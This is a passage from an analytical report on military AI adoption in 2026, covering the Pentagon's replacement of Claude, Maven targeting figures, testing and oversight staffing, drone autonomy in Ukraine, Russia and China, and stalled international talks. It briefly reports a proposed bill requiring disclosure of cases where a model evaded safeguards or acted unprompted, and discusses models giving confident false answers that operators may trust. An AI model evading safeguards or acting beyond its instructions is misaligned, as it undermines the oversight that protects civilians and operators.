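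Courts have split over two designations of Anthropic that the Pentagon issued under separate laws. A federal court in California provisionally halted one as unlawful and unfounded, according to the Swiss magazine Netzwoche's *US-Gericht stoppt Einstufung von Anthropic als Sicherheitsrisiko* (2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company had argued for more regulation of AI.

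On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has replaced Claude. On May 1 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. Not all eight are substitutes for Claude, since some are better known for chips or cloud computing than for their own models. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, the South Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽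 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported, citing the BBC, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish the move by the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems.

The switch took about seven months. Michael concludes that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, whoever made it. That seems right, since any supplier can fall behind its competitors or get into a dispute with its customer. But each added model needs its own evaluation, and Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon has not expanded its testing facilities, workforce or legal staff to match.

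Anthropic's restrictions on Claude were a safety practice that, like the locks on nuclear weapons, prevented unauthorized use. But the government controls the codes for those locks, while a contractor set the restrictions on Claude, which helps to explain why the Pentagon objected so strongly.

Without the contractor's limits, more depends on the Pentagon's own rules. The main one, Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, calls this standard deliberately loose. The June memorandum set a September 2026 deadline for updating the directive.

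### Maven and the targeting figures from Iran

Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses computer vision to find objects of military interest in images and video. The data company Palantir supplies the current version, the Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence together for the staff who choose targets. The Pentagon added Claude to the system before the 2026 war with Iran. The published figures for the system's performance all measure volume.

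| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 a day | Targets processed before computer vision | Steckler |
| 1,000 a day | Targets processed with computer vision | Steckler |
| 5,000 a day | Targets processed after the addition of Claude | Steckler |
| About 1,000 | Targets that Central Command generated and prioritized in the first 24 hours against Iran | Kane and Chaudhry |
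| About 13,000 | Strikes in the first 38 days | Kane and Chaudhry |

The first three figures came from an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and measure how many targets a process can handle. The last figure is the number of strikes American forces carried out, 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a fifteenth of the claimed capacity. If the capacity figure is accurate, processing targets had stopped being the main constraint on the campaign. Aircraft, munitions, approvals or a shortage of targets worth hitting may have mattered more.

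None of the figures measures how many of the targets were correctly identified. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts in an Army unit identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. That comparison predates Claude's addition to the system and tests only image recognition. A person can correct a mistaken identification before anyone fires, and a correctly identified building may not be a lawful target. A current accuracy figure would need to cover the whole process, including the human checks.

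If each of those checks took ten minutes, reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take about 833 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of 104 people. With half as many reviewers, each target would get five minutes. The number of reviewers or the share of proposed targets they rejected, if published, would therefore be better evidence about safety than another figure for speed.

During the war, an airstrike hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 175 children and teachers. The US military opened a formal investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insists that American forces follow the law of armed conflict "to a T". Steckler, who reports this, does not attribute the strike to Maven or Claude. He argues that faster targeting produced neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting. He compares counting targets in Iran to counting sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which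 was a notoriously poor measure of progress.

Language models pose a risk that image recognition does not, because they explain their answers fluently. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will be inclined to defer to a well-written recommendation with exact coordinates. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model. The benchmark dates from 2025, so newer models may do better, and answering such questions without access to documents is hard. The range across models is more informative than the worst score, because it shows that an operator cannot judge one model's reliability from experience with another.

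### Accounts and changed ways of working

The figure of 1.7 million users measures access. It does not distinguish a mechanic who tried GenAI.mil once from a planning staff that has reorganized its work around it. Zhu and colleagues found the same gap in companies between adopting a technology and making it routine.

One official who spoke anonymously to Vincent refuses to look at a team member's work until the team has run it through AI at least once, partly to make people learn a new skill. Another told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a private subscription to Claude accomplishes as much as four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, this second official could not connect other software to the models, use them inside an email inbox, or build agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The obstacle was that the department had provided a chat window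 without connecting it to the systems where the work takes place, not the price of the model or the official's willingness to use it.

Access to such tools may vary. In July, two months before the official complained, a Pentagon task force was teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents. Accounts from two anonymous officials are also not enough to estimate how 1.7 million people work. Better evidence would be how many people use the platform every week and which tasks units have stopped doing the old way.

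Maven comes closer to fielding, because a command used it throughout a campaign. So does the Pentagon's programme to link information and decisions across its command centres. Plumb and Horowitz report that the programme produced a basic working version in 18 months and spread it to centres around the world in another six. They credit the speed to agile development, in which operators worked directly with engineers, and to changing procedures along with the software. Plumb ran the office that led the programme, so this is an insider's account, but it matches the experience of the planners and programmers behind the Kabul airlift software.

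### Steckler's eight barriers

Jake Steckler, a research scholar at GovAI and a former Army aviation officer, has made the fullest recent list of what slows military adoption of AI. He identifies eight barriers, using autonomous drones as his example because they are among the hardest systems to adopt. He builds partly on Horowitz's work but does not sort the barriers by Horowitz's two requirements, so the last column of the table does.

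| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on devices small enough for a drone | Cost |
| Cultural inertia | The Army used drones as assistants to helicopter pilots | Organizational change |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared responsibility for buying one armed drone | Organizational change |
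| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Outside politics |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says American drones cost 100 times more to build without Chinese parts | Cost |
| Testing and evaluation | Tests take about 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft | Both |
| Integration | A warship captain postponed an AI software update during combat | Organizational change |
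| Oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Organizational change |

Four of the eight obstacles are mainly organizational, and spending more money would do little to remove them directly. Political obstacles fit neither requirement, because they arise in Congress, among voters and inside companies. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google let the contract lapse.

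Organization matters even more relative to money when the product is a chatbot. The Pentagon does not need factories or rare earth minerals to add a user to GenAI.mil, and commercial customers have already paid for much of the models' development. Using a frontier model to help with existing work takes little money and little organizational change, the combination Horowitz expects to spread fastest, but using it to redesign a headquarters takes a great deal of change. This difference can explain how the Pentagon gained 1.7 million users in about seven months but missed its July demonstrations.

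Steckler's own experience is an example of organizational resistance. In Iraq in 2006, Army aviators paired Apache helicopters with drones, and their commander says the mission success rate rose from 80 to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairing standard, using the Shadow, an older drone designed for reconnaissance. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Units began leaving it behind when they went to war, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. It named Steckler's squadron the best aviation battalion of 2021 partly for its commitment to pairing helicopters with drones.

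Steckler concludes that the military resists new methods and then, once it has chosen one, refuses to change course. The second habit could matter more for frontier models, because Hegseth's strategy has already overcome some of the resistance by requiring people to adopt AI. An organization that rewards reports of success may count accounts and prompts while useful criticism never reaches the people who buy the tools. Steckler therefore recommends ways for junior leaders to report failure without harming their careers.

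Orders from the top have failed to produce large-scale deployment before. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to deliver several thousand expendable autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds. Two officials who worked on the plan blamed bureaucratic hurdles. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so the armed services funded it and insisted on using their existing contracts. They also chose the aircraft by committee. The plan included no new doctrine, so the units that received the drones had to work out how to use them.

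Steckler expects a major war with a country such as China to lower most of the barriers to adoption, because commanders and politicians would accept more risk. But some would remain, and the armed forces would have to reorganize during the war. Waiting for an emergency is a poor way to adopt a capability that depends on training and new procedures.

### Safety staff and testing

The Pentagon cut its capacity for independent testing before it accelerated adoption. In May 2025 it ordered cuts to the office that oversees operational testing, whose reports had described ill-prepared Patriot crews and unstable Aegis displays. Steckler puts the reduction at nearly 74 percent of the staff and 80 percent of the budget. Other accounts say the staff was cut by half, and the figures probably differ because only some include contractors. Two former directors of the office warned that the cut could leave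 the armed forces with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

The division responsible for safe use of AI was also short of people. The Pentagon adopted "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, in 2021 and turned it into a plan with 64 lines of work in 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines how far the department has carried out this plan. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the AI office was restructuring after its move.

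The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each of the three people in the division. The three were not expected to review every system, because the armed services and agencies do much of the work themselves. A council meant to bring those organizations together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four organizations told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter, and GAO thinks it could lapse again. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were still unfinished.

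GAO also surveyed ten services and agencies about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) summarizes the answers:

- Nine had set up, or started to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance.
- Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
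- Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for Responsible AI.

GAO acknowledges that the ten systems cannot represent all 378. The survey also ended in August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened, and covered AI in general, including systems that recognize targets, so it is better evidence of how ready the Pentagon was for frontier models than of how it has handled them since. Two comments do apply directly to commercial models. An Air Force respondent said that companies did not reveal enough about their data and algorithms, and a Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where mistakes may matter most.

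GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with its shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email, and GAO still listed them as open in late October. The Pentagon has not always acted quickly on recommendations it agreed with. In an earlier report, GAO asked it for a timeline for defining who belongs to its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and planned to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on GAO's earlier recommendations.

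Central Command was using Claude in combat by early March 2026. A main hazard is that operators will accept a confident but mistaken answer. Testing each model with real operators before they use it for targeting is one way to control this hazard, but neither GAO nor Kane and Chaudhry describe such tests as routine. If they are not routine, safety practice had fallen nine months behind use by early December, and the lag is still growing. The lag could be shorter if the military has run such tests in secret.

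The 30-day rule can also leave operators always using a model whose tests are incomplete. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, the Pentagon deploys each one a month after release, and a thorough test takes four months. The results for the first model arrive in month four, just as the second model replaces it, and the same happens with every later model. The Pentagon could avoid this by testing faster, getting access before release or skipping some models. Adding staff would help only if they could work in parallel, because some tests require watching people use a system for weeks.

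### Whether testing delays adoption or makes it possible

Officials who regard review as delay can point to real examples. In 2012, the Navy hired a contractor to build the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, and it flew a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to retire it in 2024. By contrast, a small firm won a contract for a cheap attack drone in the summer of 2025, and American forces flew it in combat against Iran less than a year later. Soldiers can also die because equipment arrives late. The Barrier Removal Board is meant to make fast deployments like the drone's more common.

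Plumb and Horowitz argue that the Pentagon does not have to choose between speed and responsibility. In their view, human oversight and clear accountability already protect against catastrophic mistakes, and people who delay adoption out of concern about military AI misunderstand these protections. Like the Pentagon, they want faster adoption, and their disagreement with it in 2025 was over where to put the AI office. However, they wrote in August 2025, before the 30-day rule and before GAO had reported how few people worked on Responsible AI. Their argument holds only if the protections have enough staff to keep up with adoption.

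Steckler, like Kane and Chaudhry, believes that testing speeds up adoption by giving people reason to trust AI. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of many old rules but say that operators will bypass a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. Steckler's best example is a warship captain who postponed an AI update in 2024, during fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen, because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The anecdote comes from a single unnamed official, but it describes a case in which a lack of preparation, rather than excessive review, kept AI out of use.

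The history of the Patriot complicates this argument. Crews in 2003 trusted a system that tests had shown to misclassify aircraft, so poor test results do not necessarily make people cautious. Kane and Chaudhry recognize the dangers of both too much trust and too little. Testing will encourage adoption among people who distrust a good system, but it should also discourage adoption among people who trust a bad one. That second effect is a large part of testing's value, so its advocates weaken their case if they promise only that it will make the Pentagon faster.

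Steckler would keep the barriers that serve a purpose and modernize them. He proposes investing in places to test systems under attack, setting minimum requirements for how systems work together, and keeping human authority over the use of force. He would also match the amount of testing to the stakes. Troops can try a cheap, expendable drone in the field and discard it if it fails, but an advanced autonomous fighter needs years of evaluation. A frontier model is hard to place on this scale because the same product may help with spelling in one office and with targeting in another. If testing depended on the use rather than the product, the Pentagon could apply the 30-day rule to the spelling help without applying it to the targeting.

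Congress may add its own requirements. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. According to Vincent, the companies would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would have to report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of judging them significant. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt, and certify every 90 days that their information was still correct. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations.

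The bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it on October 8. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would give the Pentagon much better information about the models it buys, including faults that developers discover after delivery. But Pentagon staff would still have to read the reports, repeat the important tests and tell operators what to change.

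## AI and drones in the Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian militaries

Steckler expects a major war to lower most of the barriers that slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Russia and Ukraine have been fighting such a war since 2022. Russia has fought under sanctions, while Ukraine has a much smaller economy but a lot of foreign help. China has more money than either but has not fought a major war since 1979. All three want drones that can find and hit targets with less help from a pilot.

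### Ukraine's cheap drones

The typical weapon of the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by video, usually into the target. The simplest cost a few hundred dollars. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, and Ukrainian manufacturers built 96 percent of them.

The low price let Ukraine buy drones in huge numbers, but Ukraine also had to change how it bought and improved them. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026), an article in the US Army War College's journal, describes these changes. Charities such as Come Back Alive raise money from civilians and meet specific battlefield needs within days. Brave1, a government programme, moves commercial technology such as vision software into combat within weeks. Programmers work close to the units and send out new versions during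 the fighting. Small firms, volunteer engineers and soldiers share the development work.

Rapid feedback matters because each side keeps finding ways to jam the other's drones. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team until early 2025, was disillusioned by the experience, partly because radio noise so often cut the link between pilot and drone. One remedy, which requires no AI, is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that trails back to the pilot, because radio jamming doesn't affect the cable.

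The other remedy is terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and marks the target on the screen. Onboard software then tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. In 2024 this guidance covered only the last 100 to 1,000 metres of the flight. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, a Washington think tank, could confirm AI guidance on only about 10,000 of that year's drones, or roughly 0.5%.

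The share has since grown a great deal, though nobody has published a comparable count for 2026. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that terminal guidance became widespread on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year. From spring 2026 they attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, where a pilot's radio link is hardest to maintain.

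Steckler wrote in August 2026 that the vast majority of drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine were far from autonomous. Small drones cannot carry the computers and sensors needed to tell, for example, a working tank from a wrecked one. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes Ukrainian military AI as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person takes part in each decision.

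Two widely quoted figures are strong evidence that Ukraine has fielded drones and ground robots, but they are easy to misread as measures of autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ground robot missions, which include carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, rose from 7,511 in January to more than 30,000 in October (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). A fourfold rise in ten months is well beyond a trial, but a person may have steered almost every one of the machines counted in both figures.

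All this happened with little private investment by American standards. KSE Institute estimates that Ukrainian defence technology companies attracted about $129 million in 2025, plus undisclosed deals. A single Pentagon contract with a frontier AI developer can be worth more than the disclosed total.

### Russia's Lancet and its successors

The Lancet, made by the Russian company ZALA, is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle an area until it has a target and then dive into the target. Ruzic reports about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, at $30,000 to $35,000 per drone. Many of the targets, such as self-propelled guns and air-defence launchers, cost several million dollars. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of the strikes hit. If that is right, there were about 2,180 hits, and the drones cost roughly $39,000 to $45,000 per hit.

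The real cost was probably higher, because the count comes from open-source trackers that depend heavily on published footage, and Russian crews have little reason to publish misses. A hit may also damage the target without destroying it. Ruzic acknowledges that Russian secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how often the drones fail.

The changes in the Lancet's design are better documented. Ruzic writes that operators report problems directly to ZALA, whose engineers respond within weeks without a formal certification process. Later Lancets have better antennas, more powerful warheads and improved video. An export version unveiled in Dubai in 2025 can fly for 50 minutes, twice as long as before, and reach targets 45 kilometres away. ZALA's newest reconnaissance drone, which finds targets for the Lancet, can detect and track them automatically. Ruzic says that ZALA makes the Lancet "at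 scale" and that Russia replaces losses within days, but he gives no annual output, so it is unclear how much production has grown.

Russia has also learned to take ideas from outside its arms industry. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, also by Bondar, draws on more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. It describes how civilian engineers and volunteers developed the Molniya drone in garages before the state paid to standardize and mass-produce it. Private drone schools changed their courses much faster than the army's own schools did. Students at the private schools tested new models during training and told the engineers about problems they found.

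Russia's V2U drone is more autonomous than anything Ukraine is known to use widely. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer able to run target-recognition software, but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drones. The drones also seem to fly in groups and recognize one another by coloured markings. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy, but a missing radio is easier to verify than a claim about software.

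Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, with drones that had an autonomous guidance system. Some Russian designs use autonomy only to navigate without satellites, while others can also find and select a target, so the attack alone does not establish that software chose the targets.

### What China has bought and fielded

China is the world's largest maker of small civilian drones, so its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), should be able to buy drone hardware cheaply. Outsiders know a fair amount about what the PLA wants, less about what it has bought, and very little about what its units use every day.

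The evidence on what the PLA wants comes from its requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, in which it sought software to combine data from many sensors, improve targeting and advise commanders. Similar documents include requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and algorithms from the speech-recognition company iFlyTek, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They also include requests to deploy commercial language models. A request may not attract a good bid, and a unit that receives a product may hardly use it.

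Signed contracts are better evidence. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers 338 companies and institutions that won AI-related contracts. Nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional" vendors with no declared state ownership, and two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than any other category, but only about three each. That may be why CSET also reports that state-owned companies still lead the market and that smaller, newer firms face barriers. Civilian suppliers give the PLA access to good technology, but it is unclear whether the government's "military-civil fusion" policy brought them in.

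Public displays provide a little more evidence. China's military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft. Ruzic cites a March 2026 exercise near the southern city of Zhuhai in which a group of L30 uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted together. The parade shows that at least one of each system exists, and the exercise shows that the boats worked that day, but neither shows how many units have the equipment or whether they could repair it in a war.

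The PLA's training is a likely weakness. Conscripts serve for only two years, and hardly anyone still in uniform has fought a war. The PLA's own newspapers have for years published complaints that some commanders cannot judge a situation or make decisions without instructions. Because the PLA doubts its commanders' judgement, it may be drawn to software that advises them. Political officers share authority with commanders, and the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, has brought more of the force under its direct control. In 2024, for example, it broke up the branch responsible for space, cyber and information operations and took charge of a new force for military networks. Central control can make it quicker to set common standards for data and equipment, but the Ukrainian method depends on junior people changing equipment and tactics without waiting for permission.

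China's purges of senior officers have reached those in charge of buying weapons. In 2023 the PLA's equipment department asked for reports of corruption in purchasing since 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period, lost his post as defence minister the same year, and the Communist Party expelled him in 2024. The party expelled nine more senior officers in October 2025, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's highest-ranking officer, who had also run weapons purchasing.

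Adoption capacity theory does not clearly predict how the purges affect the PLA's adoption of AI. A purge removes senior people who could veto a change, as a lost war can, and suppliers may deliver better equipment once bribery is riskier. But officers who fear investigation may avoid signing contracts with unfamiliar firms or reporting that a favoured system has failed. Determining which effects are stronger would require knowing how long the PLA took to award and complete contracts before and after the purges.

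### Does constraint produce better choices?

Ruzic argues that armed forces under pressure make better choices than rich ones. Sanctions and losses forced Russia to care about speed, price and quantity. Western armed forces could afford to demand accuracy, reliability and documentation, so they spend five to ten years developing a few expensive systems. He says that Russia and other adversaries adapt in 6 to 18 months, and that China is combining Western technology with Russian speed. He concludes that the United States could make the same choices deliberately, for instance by testing weapons with allies at war and judging them by "cost-per-effect", a programme's total cost divided by its confirmed results.

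His example of that measure compares a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 per target, with a $30,000 munition that destroys one. The munition costs a tenth as much per target if it never misses, but the same as the Reaper if only one in ten succeeds. The example also leaves out the cost of the Reaper's missiles, the reconnaissance drone that guides the munition, and both crews. The measure counts only damage to the enemy, so a weapon that also hit friendly soldiers or civilians would score just as well.

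Ruzic's argument relies on an unclear definition of "constraint". Ruzic accepts that scarcity can ruin an army by depriving it of technology or talent, and credits only constraints that force it to value speed and economy. Unless someone can say in advance which kind a country faces, the theory can explain any result. Russia was also less constrained than it sounds. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that CSIS identified in Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States, as did 57 percent of the processors. Sanctions made these parts harder to get, but Russia still relied on the world's richest technology industry. Ukraine also had wealthy backers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funded the AI-guided Bumblebee drone, which had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025, and Britain increased its deliveries from 10,000 drones in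 2024 to 100,000 in 2025.

War is a simpler explanation for the speed. Ruzic compares countries fighting for survival or territory with Western countries whose procurement was designed for peacetime. The United States has sometimes moved just as fast, as with the cheap attack drone it used against Iran. Ruzic also cites the Pentagon's Replicator programme as a model for rapid buying, although it fell far short of its target.

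Ukraine was under attack, drones were cheap, and its armed forces let outsiders and junior soldiers shape what they used. Because these conditions occurred together, it is unclear whether any one of them would have been enough to speed up adoption or whether all three were necessary. Ruzic doubts that another country could reproduce the Ukrainian system without a comparable war.

Russia provides only limited evidence about which conditions an army needs to adopt drones quickly. Like Ukraine, it had a war and cheap drones, and it scaled up despite a more rigid army, which suggests that an army need not be open throughout. But the drones that spread fastest came through the open parts of the system, such as garages and private schools. China would be the best test because it has cheap drones and no war. If the PLA fielded AI-guided drones as quickly as Ukraine did, war could not be essential.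 Ruzic's account of China cannot settle this because, as he says, he infers it from outward signs rather than from documents on how Chinese institutions work.

His strongest point still holds despite these objections: weapons that do well in controlled trials can fail against an enemy who adapts, and a buyer who hears from users every week will learn of the failure sooner. Feedback from users also improved the Kabul airlift software, though the American military was not short of money.

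### Testing, human approval and reporting

A secretive military may have safety practices that outsiders cannot see, so the table separates evidence that a practice is missing from a lack of information.

| Practice | Ukraine | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | State-supported trials, including in combat; safety standards unclear | Much of it takes place in combat | No reliable information on fielded systems |
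| Human approval of each target | Usual | Missing on the V2U after launch, normal on piloted drones | No reliable information |
| Public reporting of friendly fire and civilian harm | No regular figures for AI-guided drones | No regular figures for AI-guided drones | No recent combat to report on |

In Ukraine, human approval of attacks did not lag behind the adoption of FPV drones, because the first ones could not hit anything without a pilot. Like the separate capsules of early nuclear bombs, this safeguard came from a limitation of the weapon, and it could disappear as drones improve. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* still called human oversight "critical" in decisions to attack, but Ukraine was already working to reduce soldiers' role in combat.

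Terminal guidance has already weakened one part of that oversight. If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has marked a target, the drone carries on and the pilot cannot call it off. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last 1,000 metres in 36 seconds and the last 100 in less than four. If the target is a damaged truck, an ambulance could stop beside it in half a minute. Drone designers face the same choice that designers of nuclear locks did, between keeping control of a weapon and ensuring that it works. They could make the drone abandon its attack when it loses the link, but then jamming would defeat it again.

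Ukraine's combat trials could catch many faults. In 2025 it opened a programme called Test in Ukraine to foreign manufacturers who wanted to try their weapons in the war. A combat trial shows whether a drone can survive jamming, but it is a poor way to measure how often the drone hits the wrong target, because the crew may never learn who was in the vehicle the drone hit. To measure that, developers would need labelled images or a test range where they know which targets are correct.

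For the V2U, the evidence suggests that a safety practice is missing, not just information about one. A person may choose the area the drone searches, but without a radio nobody can approve the particular target. In April 2026, CSIS also reported that Russia had kept using and revising the drone despite civilian casualties. By early December the safety lag was therefore at least eight months, unless Russia had added a check since the report. In a 2023 United Nations debate quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many countries prioritized human control but said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

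The V2U also shows a limit of the iterative development that Ding recommends. Frequent revision fixes the faults that users report and their commanders care about. An army that wants more range will get it, but harm to civilians may continue through successive versions.

Ruzic is less reliable on how the Lancet picks its targets. He writes that Russian target-selection software works "without meaningful human review", but in his own example from January 2026, somebody had probably seen the target and decided to hit it. A reconnaissance drone sent the coordinates of the target, a German-made anti-aircraft gun, before the Lancet attacked.

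No conclusion about Chinese military practice is safe. Ruzic discusses two essays by Wang Ronghui in the PLA's newspaper, which treat an opponent's slow human decisions as a weakness to exploit. The essays are evidence of how one military writer thinks about Western safeguards, but not of whether a Chinese officer has to approve a strike or what tests a system must pass before a unit receives it.

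Ruzic proposes that the West keep ethical review but limit it to 72 hours instead of six months. That may be enough time to answer a legal question about a familiar type of drone, but it is too short to watch trained crews use a new one. Just Security, a legal and policy forum, argues that procurement is slow partly because it takes time to check whether a system is technically sound, and that shortening procurement too far would remove the chance to intervene.

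### The 2026 summit and the talks in Geneva

Governments tried to agree on such practices at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. The resulting document, *Pathways to Action*, is not legally binding. It invites states to test systems for defined uses, review the legality of new weapons, train people before they operate a system, and keep records that allow incident reporting. It also says that decision-support software should support human judgement, not replace it, and that the people who will use a system should take part in its development and testing, a step the US Navy neglected with the touch screens on the *McCain*.

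Support was weaker than before. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that 85 states attended, 35 endorsed the text at first, and 40 had endorsed it by late February. A later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 endorsers, including Ukraine but not Russia.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
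| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 on the later list | No | No |

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports delegates as saying that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The declaration leaves out three of the five main recommendations from the summit's own expert commission: a binding agreement to keep human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS finds the omission of the nuclear agreement unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 United Nations resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

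In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn warn that armed forces are fielding AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies", if they have any, with little chance to learn from one another. They also warn that diplomats may end up writing rules for systems that no longer resemble those in use. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to continue the summits on military AI without waiting for the United States and China, and to focus on practical help with using AI safely.

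They are right about the diplomacy, but they do not survey what armed forces do. A memo from Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* gives the example of India, which deployed an AI-based air-defence network in 2024 before it had fully written the procedures for using it. Horowitz directs Perry World House, so this is not independent support. Counting signatures cannot replace a survey either, because the United States did not sign in 2026 but has a directive on autonomous weapons, while a state that signed may have no rules of its own.

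Talks on binding rules have moved even more slowly. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva. The convention decides by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument of undecided legal status, and a group of experts will report in 2028. Two EU diplomats cited in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) named Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among the other countries that resisted binding rules. All four had endorsed the text from A Coruña, so support for voluntary principles is weak evidence that a government will accept legal limits on its weapons.

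## Which companies buy AI and use it widely

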